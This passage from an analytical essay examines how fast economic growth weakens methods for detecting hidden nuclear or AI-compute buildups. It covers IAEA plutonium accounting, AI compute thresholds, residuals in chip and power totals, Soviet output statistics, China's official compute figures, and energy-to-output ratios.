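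Weekly balances also do little to detect someone who takes a significant quantity in small amounts. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which someone takes it all at once. Eight kilograms a year is about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Adding up the 52 balances helps if their errors are independent, because the total then has an error of 11 kg instead of 80. Even then, inspectors could reliably detect only losses above about 36 kg. If the instruments have a constant bias, the errors don't average out and the total is no better than an annual balance.

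Lyman considers weekly balances impractical because emptying, cleaning and measuring a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant runs, which is called near-real-time accounting. Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, had such a system, and its operator described it in 2001 as fully operational. In 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe had been leaking for eight months and had lost solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. The first sign came from the plant's accounting staff, who found less plutonium arriving than the shipping figures implied. This was an easy test of the system because nobody was trying to hide the loss.

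Investigating a discrepancy can also take years. By 1994 a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, and its operator believed that most of it was stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure these deposits only to within about 15 percent, so the measurements could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The operator spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing equipment, and took more than two years to bring the unexplained amount below 10 kg. A plant growing by 30 percent a year would be 1.7 times as large at the end of a two-year investigation.

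Measurements may have improved since then. Lyman infers that they had not by 2005, because the IAEA's expected error for reprocessing plants was still 1 percent. The agency's current glossary gives the same figure but attributes it to operating experience in the 1970s, so the unchanged number is weak evidence about modern instruments. Still, detecting a loss of 8 kg with one balance a year would take a very large improvement. The plant in the example would need an error of 0.03 percent, and that error would have to shrink by a further factor of 1.3 for every year of 30 percent growth.

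IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019) acknowledges that larger plants have larger absolute errors. It lists near-real-time accounting as one tool, but suggests that operators of large plants add measures such as short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring of tanks, instead of ever more frequent balances. At one plant that makes plutonium into fuel powder, 142 neutron detectors track the material as it moves. Inspectors also put seals on doors and containers, and cameras on the routes by which material could leave, which they call containment and surveillance.

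Growth affects seals and cameras less than accounting, because they don't depend on the difference between two large numbers. A broken seal is just as informative in a plant that handles 80,000 kg as in one that handles 8,000 kg. But seals and cameras work only where inspectors have access. Lyman quotes the designers of the system at Rokkasho, who considered open cooperation between the operator, the state and the IAEA the most important factor in its success. A country secretly building weapons is unlikely to cooperate so openly. Miller's argument therefore seems right about accounting at large plants, but the case for safeguards as a whole depends mostly on the other measures.

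### Ordinary activity above the threshold

Even perfect measurements would not help detect an unusual buildup if ordinary activity also exceeded the threshold. Laws on AI already have this problem. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In 2023 only four known models were above that threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts in five steps how many there will be by the end of 2028.

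1. It projects the total computing used for AI, which grows by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4) and the historical trend (6.3), with three times as much weight on the forecast.
2. It assigns 40 percent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that.
3. It picks the size of the year's largest training run, usually between 5 and 50 percent of all training.
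4. It divides the training total among models of different sizes as in 2017–2023. In a typical year, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the total, and models in the next tenfold range used about 9 percent.
5. It fills each size range with models until the computing runs out, then counts those above each threshold. Kumar and Manning repeated this 1,000 times with different random values.

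They also tested a moving threshold, which covers every new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest model so far. The table gives their middle estimates, and the brackets show the range that contains 90 percent of the results.

| Year | All models above 10²⁵ by year's end | All models above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
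|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The contrast between 165 and 15 overstates the difference, because the fixed thresholds count every model released so far, while the moving one counts only a single year's models. The middle estimates imply that about 48 new models would pass 10²⁵ operations in 2028, roughly three times as many as the moving threshold would cover. A regulator could probably handle 48 models a year, but the number would keep rising.

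The steady count under the moving threshold also follows largely from the method, which assumes that computing will be divided among large and small models as it was in the past. Past counts give this assumption some support. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no clear trend. All the counts that Kumar and Manning checked for 2020–2023 fell within their model's 90 percent ranges, but this is a fairly weak test because they had fitted the model to data from the same years and some of the ranges are wide.

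Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar conclusions a month later with a different method. It projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, 80 a year later and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure could range from about 60 to more than 500, depending on how much companies invest and how many of them compete near the top. Both forecasts use the same database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent results would be. The database also leaves out many smaller models, so both forecasts probably undercount when a threshold is far below the compute used to train the largest models.

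Outsiders can have trouble telling who has crossed a threshold. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10²⁵ operations in mid-2025, it found 33, plus another 22 that were probably below that threshold but might have been above it. Many developers no longer publish how much computing they use, so researchers often have to infer it from test scores. In checks against models with known figures, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average.

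The same thing would happen with factories or data centres. A trigger at 150 megawatts would have singled out the largest AI data centres in mid-2024, but the 96 sites in the latest public survey average about 200 megawatts. Setting the trigger well above ordinary activity only delays this. If it starts at ten times the size of the largest ordinary site, such sites will reach it in 78 years at 3 percent annual growth, in just under nine years at 30 percent, and in a little over three if they double yearly. The computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a tenfold margin would last 17 months.

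### Thresholds that officials can move

Lawmakers have partly anticipated this by providing ways to update thresholds. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of American export rules, set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and gave officials similar power, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses 10²⁶ operations. It requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can make them.

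Such updates need to be frequent. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, then after a year a threshold is five times lower relative to the largest runs than officials intended. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which a regulator would reset the threshold every three months. At that rate of growth, the largest run would grow by about half between resets.

Tying the threshold to the largest model has drawbacks too. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about nine times the previous record. A threshold at one-tenth of the record would have jumped from about 5 × 10²⁴ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A new model the size of GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time, would have become exempt, although its risks had not changed. The regulator would also have to know about the largest model, which a secret project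 would hide. A moving threshold is therefore a kind of baseline, and it can be wrong in similar ways. Kumar and Manning point out that whether it is better than a fixed one depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of computing or from the amount relative to others.

### When a smaller amount becomes dangerous

Raising the threshold as the economy grows would be reasonable if the dangerous amount rose too, but for computing that amount may be falling. Suppose some dangerous piece of work takes a 130-megawatt data centre today. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI gives for a large Amazon site, that data centre would hold about 83,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed for 100 days, they could complete a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

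If computing per watt grows 1.6-fold a year, the same work will need only 12 megawatts in five years, close to the estimated 10-megawatt limit of satellite searches. Better algorithms reduce the requirement further, by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year according to estimates that Epoch AI cites. The table combines the two effects.

| Years from now | More efficient chips only | Chips, and algorithms improving 1.8-fold a year | Chips, and algorithms improving 5.3-fold a year |
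|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 81 MW | 45 MW | 15 MW |
| 2 | 51 MW | 16 MW | 1.8 MW |
| 3 | 32 MW | 5.4 MW | 0.2 MW |
| 5 | 12 MW | 0.7 MW | 0.003 MW |

The last figure is about the power of an electric kettle, which suggests that the fastest estimate can't hold for five years. But even the slower estimate puts the site below the satellite limit within three years. Using a finished AI system also gets cheaper each year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running language models at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

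A builder can also stay under a limit on site size by splitting the work among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a government trying to evade a treaty would spread a training run over many small or medium-sized data centres, with perhaps 5,000 chips each. In the illustration, 17 such sites, each drawing about 8 megawatts, could do the work of the 130-megawatt site if the connections between them did not slow the training. Scher and Thiergart count better algorithms and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification, and conclude that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

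Uranium enrichment went through a similar change. The older method, gaseous diffusion, needed large buildings and a great deal of electricity. Centrifuges need far less space and power. Miller, quoted by Cochran, estimated that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, one significant quantity, would probably draw less than 100 kilowatts and occupy about 500 square metres. The satellite programme described earlier looked only for construction sites of more than 8,000 square metres. A floor-area or power threshold that reliably caught diffusion plants would miss a centrifuge plant of this size.

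Experts disagree even about the threshold for plutonium. Cochran reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. By its estimates, a country with little technical skill would need 3 kg of plutonium for a one-kiloton bomb, and a highly skilled one only 1 kg. So better technology lowers the amount here too, but physics limits how far it can fall. If there is a similar minimum for the computing needed to build a dangerous AI system, nobody knows what it is.

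As more ordinary models or sites cross a threshold, the natural response is to raise it, and Kumar and Manning's moving threshold does this automatically. But if the danger lies in reaching a fixed level of ability, better chips and algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. At the slower estimate of algorithmic progress, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations five years from now would be as capable as one trained with about 2 × 10²⁶ today. If a regulator had raised the threshold tenfold by then, the law would exempt models more capable than those it originally covered. Keeping the threshold fixed would cover these models, along with a large and growing number of harmless ones.

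### Where fixed thresholds still work

Fixed thresholds cope best with growth when the dangerous thing comes in countable items. According to the IAEA's glossary, facilities that handle only whole items, such as fuel assemblies, should have no material unaccounted for, and any other result means that something is wrong. The threshold is then a single missing item. As the industry grows, inspectors have more items to count, but counting doesn't lose precision the way measuring plutonium in solution does.

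Fixed thresholds also work where ordinary activity produces none of the dangerous thing. Since 1995, inspectors at enrichment plants have wiped surfaces and analysed the particles they collect. A plant that makes only fuel for power stations should not contain particles of highly enriched uranium, so finding some is strong evidence of cheating, however large the plant is. Miller thought this sampling had dramatically improved the IAEA's ability to detect highly enriched uranium production at declared plants. Observers of AI or robotics would need an equally distinctive trace, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one training a permitted model.

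A limit on a particular site can also work, as the permits for xAI's gas turbines in Memphis showed. But it detects violations only at sites already declared, and the owner can ask for a larger permit as the business grows.

For training runs and data centres in general, a fixed threshold is most useful as a first filter. Kumar and Manning cite the argument that the amount of computing is easy to measure and roughly tracks ability, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine more closely. Regulators can then set the threshold low enough to allow for better algorithms, and crossing it leads to a cheap check instead of an alarm. As with satellite searches, when the economy grows, regulators will have to make the checks cheaper, do more of them, or find another way to tell which sites and models above the threshold matter.

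## Subtracting known uses from totals of power, machinery and chips

Observers can also look for a buildup without first finding the site. They measure the total supply of something a buildup needs, such as electricity, machinery or AI chips, and subtract every use they know about. The remainder, called the residual, may include supplies used by a hidden buildup, but it also includes ordinary uses the observers failed to list and any errors they made. The "material unaccounted for" at a nuclear plant is a residual of this kind.

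This method has an advantage when the economy grows fast, because the total and its known uses grow together and observers don't have to forecast normal growth or estimate it from past data. But they are looking for a difference between two large numbers, and a small percentage error in either can be larger than that difference.

### How errors combine

If *T* is the measured total and *C* is the sum of the known uses, the residual is

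*R* = *T* − *C*.

Subtracting makes the quantity smaller but not its error. If the errors in *T* and *C* are independent and have standard deviations σ(*T*) and σ(*C*), the standard error of the residual is

σ(*R*) = √(σ(*T*)² + σ(*C*)²).

Suppose a region uses 10,000 megawatts (MW) of electricity and an observer measures both the total and the known uses with an error of 2 percent.

| Hidden use | Known uses | Standard error of the residual | Hidden use divided by error |
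|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 MW | 6,000 MW | 233 MW | 17 |
| 1,000 MW | 9,000 MW | 269 MW | 3.7 |
| 300 MW | 9,700 MW | 279 MW | 1.1 |
| 100 MW | 9,900 MW | 281 MW | 0.36 |

The observer would easily detect 4,000 MW of hidden use and could estimate it to within about 6 percent. If only a 100 MW site is hidden, or 1 percent of the total, the error is nearly three times the size of the hidden use, and the residual is negative about 36 percent of the time. An alarm set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate would detect that site about 10 percent of the time.

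The hidden use would have to be about 9 percent of the total for the observer to detect it 95 percent of the time at the same false-alarm rate. To detect a hidden use of 1 percent as reliably, the observer would need errors of about 0.2 percent on both figures.

Errors that affect the total and the known uses by the same percentage distort the residual less. If every meter in the region reads 2 percent high, the residual is only 2 percent too high. Observers therefore get a more accurate residual when they measure supply and use with the same instruments and units. Overlooked uses distort the residual more than random errors do, because they all push it upwards.

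### Figures from different dates

If the total and the known uses are from different dates, growth between those dates adds another error. The table shows how much an indicator grows in three months and how close the two dates must be to keep this error below 1 percent.

| Yearly growth | Growth in three months | Longest gap for a mismatch under 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.7% | 4 months |
| 30% | 6.8% | 14 days |
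| 40% | 8.8% | 11 days |
| 100% | 19% | 5 days |

Suppose again that 1 percent of the total is hidden, but now every measurement is perfect and the list of known uses is three months older than the total. With growth of 3 percent a year, the residual is 1.7 percent of the total. With growth of 40 percent a year, it is 9 percent, and nearly all of that is ordinary growth. If the total is instead three months older than the list, the residual at 40 percent growth is negative and doesn't reveal the hidden use.

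The observer can scale up the older figure, but this requires knowing the growth rate, and the method was supposed to work without it. If growth may be between 30 and 50 percent a year, the corrected residual lies between −0.7 and 2.8 percent of the total. This problem mostly doesn't arise with electricity, because a grid operator can meter supply and use in the same hour. It is harder to avoid with machinery and chips, which may spend months in transit or storage between sale and first use.

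### Secret machinery in Soviet statistics

Freeman's *A New Source for Figures on Soviet Military Output* describes how CIA analysts used subtraction in the late 1950s and early 1960s to estimate Soviet production of military equipment. The Soviet government kept this production secret, but its economic statistics had to cover all industry, so the analysts reasoned that the totals must include weapons somewhere. They suspected that weapons were counted under "machine building", partly because the government had put its atomic programme under a "Ministry of Medium Machine Building".

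Soviet handbooks gave growth rates and percentages but left out absolute values in roubles, so the analysts had to work out the value for one year from scattered remarks and use the published percentages to calculate the others. A budget speech put the savings from a 1 percent cut in industrial costs at 13.70 billion roubles, which confirmed their figure for the output of state industry to within a fraction of a percent.

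The machinery calculation starts with an official total and subtracts one item after another. The table gives the results in billions of roubles at 1955 prices.

| What remains after each step | 1955 | 1958 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine building and metalworking, official category | 174 | 255 |
| Without metalworking and specialised repair firms | 140 | 207 |
| Without double counting and unfinished machines | 112 | 163 |
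| Without other repair work | 106 | 153 |
| Without consumer goods, adjusted for foreign trade | 100 | 144 |
| Without civilian investment | 50 | 62 |

The last row is the residual, the value of military and other secret equipment. It leaves out repairs, spare parts and probably ordinary ammunition. Subtraction worked mainly because the residual was so large, about half of all capital equipment in 1955 and 43 percent in 1958.

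The economists Alec Nove and Alfred Zauberman had meanwhile noticed a suspiciously large addition to "state reserves" in Soviet national income figures, and concluded that it must include armaments. Freeman subtracted an allowance for other reserves from this addition and got 46 billion roubles of military equipment for 1955 and 58 billion for 1958, each only 4 billion below the residual for that year.

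This agreement is good evidence that the analysts had found the right categories, but the figures are less precise than it suggests. Nove and Zauberman's estimate for 1955 ranged from 47 to 57 billion roubles before the allowance for other reserves, and Freeman used the middle of that range. Their later estimate was for 1957, so the 58 billion for 1958 is a rough extension of it. Freeman considered the findings too uncertain for official estimates.

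The residual is also much better evidence that secret production existed than of how fast it was growing. Assuming an error of 5 percent in each of the last two figures in the subtraction, the residual for 1958 would have an error of about 8 billion roubles, and its increase of 12 billion since 1955 would have an error of about 10 billion. The uncertainty about the increase may have been smaller, because errors that were the same in both years would partly cancel.

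Soviet machinery output was growing by about 13 percent a year, fast enough to make some of the steps harder. Factories' reported production spending included work on unfinished machines, and in a growing industry the amount of unfinished work rises every year. If a machine takes six months to build and its costs accrue evenly, this rise accounts for about 3 percent of spending at 13 percent annual growth and about 8 percent at 40 percent. An analyst who didn't subtract it would mistake spending on unfinished civilian machines for spending on hidden weapons.

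Changing definitions caused more trouble. The official total of 255 billion roubles, which the analysts found in a textbook, did not fit their other data. They concluded that after 1955 the category covered only repairs by specialised firms, which left out repair work worth 12.5 billion roubles at the 1955 level, a quarter of that year's residual. They had no direct evidence of the change, but the published growth rates were consistent if it had happened. Statisticians would probably have to redefine many such categories in an economy that reorganised as fast as Binder's model implies.

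### Tracing power lines in the Urals

Other CIA analysts estimated how much electricity Soviet nuclear plants used, because a plant's output of bomb material is proportional to the power it uses. They estimated how much power the regions around these plants generated and subtracted ordinary consumption. In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how a colleague, Charles Reeves, approached the same problem by tracing the power lines that supplied each plant.

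In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph of the control room of the Urals power network in a Soviet magazine. He had once controlled Boston's electricity supply from a similar room. A large board on the wall showed power stations, substations and the lines between them, but censors had covered the names and meters. He worked out in several steps what the board showed.

1. He recognised one station, a hydroelectric plant near Perm, because a trade journal had printed a diagram of its connections.
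2. He followed its lines to other stations, using published reports of new lines.
3. He counted symbols that seemed to represent generators and compared them with what a British delegation had seen at two of the stations.
4. He checked the routes against photographs from camera balloons that had drifted over the Soviet Union.
5. He calculated how much power could flow to each nuclear plant from the capacity of the lines and generators.

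One clue was a Soviet book's description of a power line running 102 miles from Nizhnyaya Tura, apparently to the city of Sverdlovsk. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. He recalled using 103 Soviet publications, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated the enrichment plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15 percent. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and a detailed study of the pictures showed his estimate was about 10 percent high. The plant's supply was about half that of America's Oak Ridge enrichment plant, which used about 2,000 MW according to Lowenhaupt's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

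Tracing has a statistical advantage because its error depends mostly on the size of the site, while the error of subtraction depends on the size of the whole region. Reeves estimated 150 MW, plus or minus 30 percent, for the plutonium complex at Kyshtym, and up to 100 MW for a third site. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the region generated 6,000 MW and the economists knew both generation and ordinary use to within 5 percent. Their estimate for the three sites together would have an error of about 380 MW, more than twice Reeves's estimate for Kyshtym. They also couldn't have told how much power went to each site.

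The layout of the network helped Reeves because one large power station existed only to supply two of the nuclear sites, so he had few ordinary users to subtract there. But power figures did not show what a site was for. Analysts learned from the U-2 photographs that the third site was a factory and store for nuclear weapons. Their best early evidence about another secret site, near Tomsk, came from a former resident's fur hat, which carried traces of slightly enriched uranium.

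Reeves needed eight months of tracing to reach his estimate. An economy growing by 40 percent a year would expand by a quarter in that time, and if the network grew as quickly, his estimate would have been out of date by the time he finished it. AI systems could probably read the documents and photographs in hours today, but they would still have to wait for someone to publish a document about each new line or photograph it.

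Neither method detects electricity that never enters the public grid. Power from the gas-fired plants that American developers want to build beside their data centres would be missing from both the grid's total and its known uses, so the residual would not change. The Soviet statistics were unusual in covering all electricity, because planners needed a complete total.

### AI chips without a named owner

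Chips suit subtraction better than electricity in one respect, because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and most report their revenue, so outsiders can estimate a world total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its estimate on revenue, prices and analysts' reports. In most of its 90 percent confidence intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* then divides the total among the companies that own the chips.

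Koopmanschap and Barten use this count in their study of treaty enforcement. They report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide to named companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to Chinese customers as a group and put 3.36 million in a category called "Other".

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025 despite American export controls, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI thinks most of these chips passed through server makers or smaller cloud companies, so the table below subtracts them from "Other".

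| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese customers, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 |
| Smuggled to China | 0.66 (0.29–1.6) |
| Everyone else | 2.7 (1.8–3.1) |

The brackets in the last row reflect only the uncertainty about smuggling. Most of the chips in that row probably have ordinary owners. According to Epoch AI, dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia chips. Others belong to national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada, and Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. "Other" is the category for chips that Epoch AI can't break down in detail, not a count of missing chips.

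Koopmanschap and Barten recognise this. They expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million chips, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is a judgement about what further research would find, and it is very loose. A million H100-equivalents is nearly twice what xAI owned at the end of 2025 and a hundred times the capacity of the smallest site they think satellites can reliably detect.

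Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the institute had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from its "Other" category, which inflated both that category and the world total by around a million H100-equivalents. It corrected the mistake in April. The error was only about 5 percent of the world total, but it was as large as the biggest hidden cluster that Koopmanschap and Barten considered possible.

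Smaller errors matter too, because Epoch AI calculates the largest companies' holdings mainly from their shares of Nvidia's revenue. These companies pay roughly 5 to 10 percent less than other buyers, so they get about 3 to 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average buyer. Ignoring this discount would wrongly count 2 or 3 percent of all Nvidia's chips in the remainder, making it about a tenth too large. An error in the world total matters less, because it changes the named holdings and the remainder in roughly the same proportion.

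Timing is a larger problem, because chips can take weeks or months to start working after Nvidia records the sale. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. If that was true of all AI chips, shipments in the last quarter of 2025 came to at least 3 million H100-equivalents, more than everything in the last row of the table. Someone who compared chips sold with chips running in data centres would therefore find millions missing even if nobody had hidden any.

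The remainder can grow even as coverage improves. According to Epoch AI, the five largest owners' share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Everyone else's share fell from 37 to 29 percent, but their capacity still rose because total capacity grew far more than enough to offset the fall. The latest figures are also nearly a year old. If capacity has doubled since then and the shares haven't changed, the figure in the last row of the table is now above 5 million.

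Even a complete list of owners would not show how the chips are used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading AI developers used at the end of 2025. The middle estimates range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for xAI, now called SpaceXAI, to 1.74 million for OpenAI, and add up to 6.1 million. Subtracting them from the world total leaves about 14 million.

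Most of that capacity has ordinary explanations. Cloud companies rent chips to many other customers, Google and Meta use them to choose advertisements, and some were still waiting to be installed. But the cheat in the opening example took over existing clusters instead of building new ones. An observer looking for that kind of diversion would have to explain how all 14 million are used. That residual is three times as large as the 4.5 million with no named company as owner.

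### China's disputed total

All these calculations depend on a reliable total, but even national totals can be hard to interpret. On 21 April 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at China's industry ministry, said the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops at the end of March (Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS*, 2026). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

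The *South China Morning Post* suggested that this might point to a "dark pool" of computing power. Its report, published in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compared the ministry's figure with China's capacity in the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The comparison is misleading for two reasons, both acknowledged in the report. China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the Top500, and the ranking uses more demanding calculations. By that standard, the ministry's figure would shrink to roughly 120 to 230 exaflops. That is still about 400 to 700 times the Top500 figure, but the Top500 does not cover all the computers in China.

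A count of AI chips is a better comparison. World Internet Conference (2026) says the 1,882 exaflops are measured in 16-bit arithmetic, a common AI format. An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaflop in that format, so the ministry's total is equivalent to about 1.9 million H100 chips. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives an official total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

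These figures are close to outsiders' earlier estimates. Epoch AI's estimates of legal and smuggled chips add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and those in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* add up to about the same number inside China. ChinaTalk took many of its numbers from Epoch AI, so the two are not independent, but the official total comes from a separate source and is slightly lower. The announcement is therefore poor evidence of a huge hidden stock of chips.

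The official total is still too imprecise to show how many chips smugglers brought in. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought 460,000 H100-equivalents legally from abroad and 904,000 from domestic makers. Subtracting both from the total of 1.6 million leaves about 250,000. But the remainder is about 650,000 if all the known uses are at the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges, and slightly negative if they are all at the high ends. The subtraction is therefore consistent with no smuggling, though the indictments and press investigations make that very unlikely.

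Using figures from different dates would make this worse. Between the end of December and the end of March, the official totals rose by 292 exaflops, or 18 percent. An observer who subtracted the chips known in December from the total for March would find nearly 300,000 extra H100-equivalents solely because the dates differ. That is about the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for all smuggling through 2025.

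Official bodies also disagree with each other. For the end of June 2026, the industry ministry put computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development put it at 2,400, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The gap equals the capacity of more than 200,000 H100 chips, or twenty sites of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

The definition may also have changed over time. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao 2025) reports 788 exaflops for June 2025 and cites a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037 by the end of that year. The official figure for December was 53 percent above the forecast and twice the June figure. American export controls had interrupted legal imports of Nvidia's chips during 2025, so at least part of the jump probably came from counting more kinds of equipment. Freeman's analysts had the same difficulty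 with Soviet repair work, though they had enough other statistics to find a probable explanation.

When the total is uncertain, a second estimate by a different method can help. ChinaTalk counted chips and had another author independently estimate how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train and run their AI models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including capacity that the companies rent abroad. The authors compared results only at the end, but they trust the figure only to within a factor of ten. The 90 percent range for the chip count alone is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the close agreement was partly luck.

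The rented capacity, about a million H100-equivalents, is also the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. None of it would appear in a total for chips inside China. An observer who wants to know how much computing capacity one country's companies control also has to subtract the known uses of data centres in many other countries.

### Smaller accounts

Subtraction can work much better for a single company than for a country or the world. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves a residual of 50,000, or 37 percent of its imports. If both counts were wrong by 2 percent, the error in the residual would be only about 3,200.

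The same processors would not show up in a worldwide calculation, because they are equivalent to about 111,000 H100 chips, roughly half a percent of the world total and far less than the error in that total. Reeves had a similar advantage in the Urals, where he could study the lines to one plant instead of the electricity use of a whole region. Observers of a fast-growing economy could keep the hidden share large by keeping a separate account for each company, power station or substation. They would need far more data, and someone who took a little from every account could still escape notice.

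Growth also affects accounts as small as a single company's. If a cloud company triples its stock of chips every year and takes five months to install each delivery, 37 percent of the chips it has bought will be missing from its data centres at any time. This example is not a claim about Megaspeed, but it shows that a large residual can arise without smuggling. Epoch AI allows that none of Megaspeed's missing processors may have gone to China. To settle such a case, an investigator would need delivery dates for individual chips or records tracing each one from the factory.

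## Ratios between indicators that normally move together

A ratio-based indicator is one indicator divided by another that normally moves with it, such as energy use per unit of output. Like subtraction, it works without a growth forecast. It also requires less detail, because the observer needs two totals instead of a list of every user.

Let *E* be a country's energy use and *Y* its output. In logarithms, the ratio becomes a difference:

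ln(*E*/*Y*) = ln *E* − ln *Y*.

If energy use *E* and reported output *Y* both grow at rate *g*, their logarithms each rise by *g* a year, so the difference ln *E* − ln *Y* stays the same, whatever *g* is. A hidden site raises this difference because it adds to *E* but reports no output. If the site uses a share *s* of all energy, the difference rises by −ln(1 − *s*), which is close to *s* when *s* is small.

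Suppose, for illustration, that a country uses 100 TWh of electricity this year, and that growth over the next year may be 30 to 50 percent. Growth turns out to be 30 percent, and a hidden site takes 4 percent of all electricity. Total use is then about 135 TWh, well within the 130 to 150 TWh that the observer expected without a site. But electricity per unit of output rises by 4.2 percent, and it would rise by the same amount at any other growth rate. Sudden, lasting jumps in growth limit the evidence from a single indicator, but they also cancel out of the ratio if they raise electricity use and output equally.

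The drawback of using a ratio is extra noise. If energy and output each have an independent error of 2 percent, the ratio has an error of 2.8 percent, which halves the information in each reading. With the earlier threshold of 4.6, an observer would need about five annual readings instead of three to find a site that kept a 4 percent share.

Growth cancels out of a ratio fully only if both quantities grow at the same percentage rate. Economists describe this relation by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 percent change in another. If energy use rises by only 0.9 percent for every 1 percent rise in output, the ratio of energy use to output drifts down as the economy grows, even when nothing unusual is happening.

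| Yearly growth of output | Yearly fall in energy per unit of output |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 6.7% |

An observer could ignore this drift for years at 3 percent growth, but at 50 percent growth, one year of drift would cancel out nearly all the effect of a 4 percent site. Knowing the elasticity would let the observer correct for the drift, but the elasticity has to be estimated from past data, and getting it wrong by 0.1 produces errors as large as those in the table.

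### Night light and reported growth

The best evidence that ratios can expose outliers comes from satellite images of the world at night. Places usually give off more light as they get richer, and governments can't easily falsify it. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) compared light with GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. The light data came from American weather satellites, which recorded brightness on a scale from 0 to 63 for every patch of land slightly less than a square kilometre at the equator. The analysis removed each country's average and each year's worldwide average to control for lasting national differences in lighting habits and for changes of satellite. When a country's light grew by an extra 10 percent, its GDP typically grew by an extra 3 percent. Light explained about 21 percent of the remaining variation in GDP.

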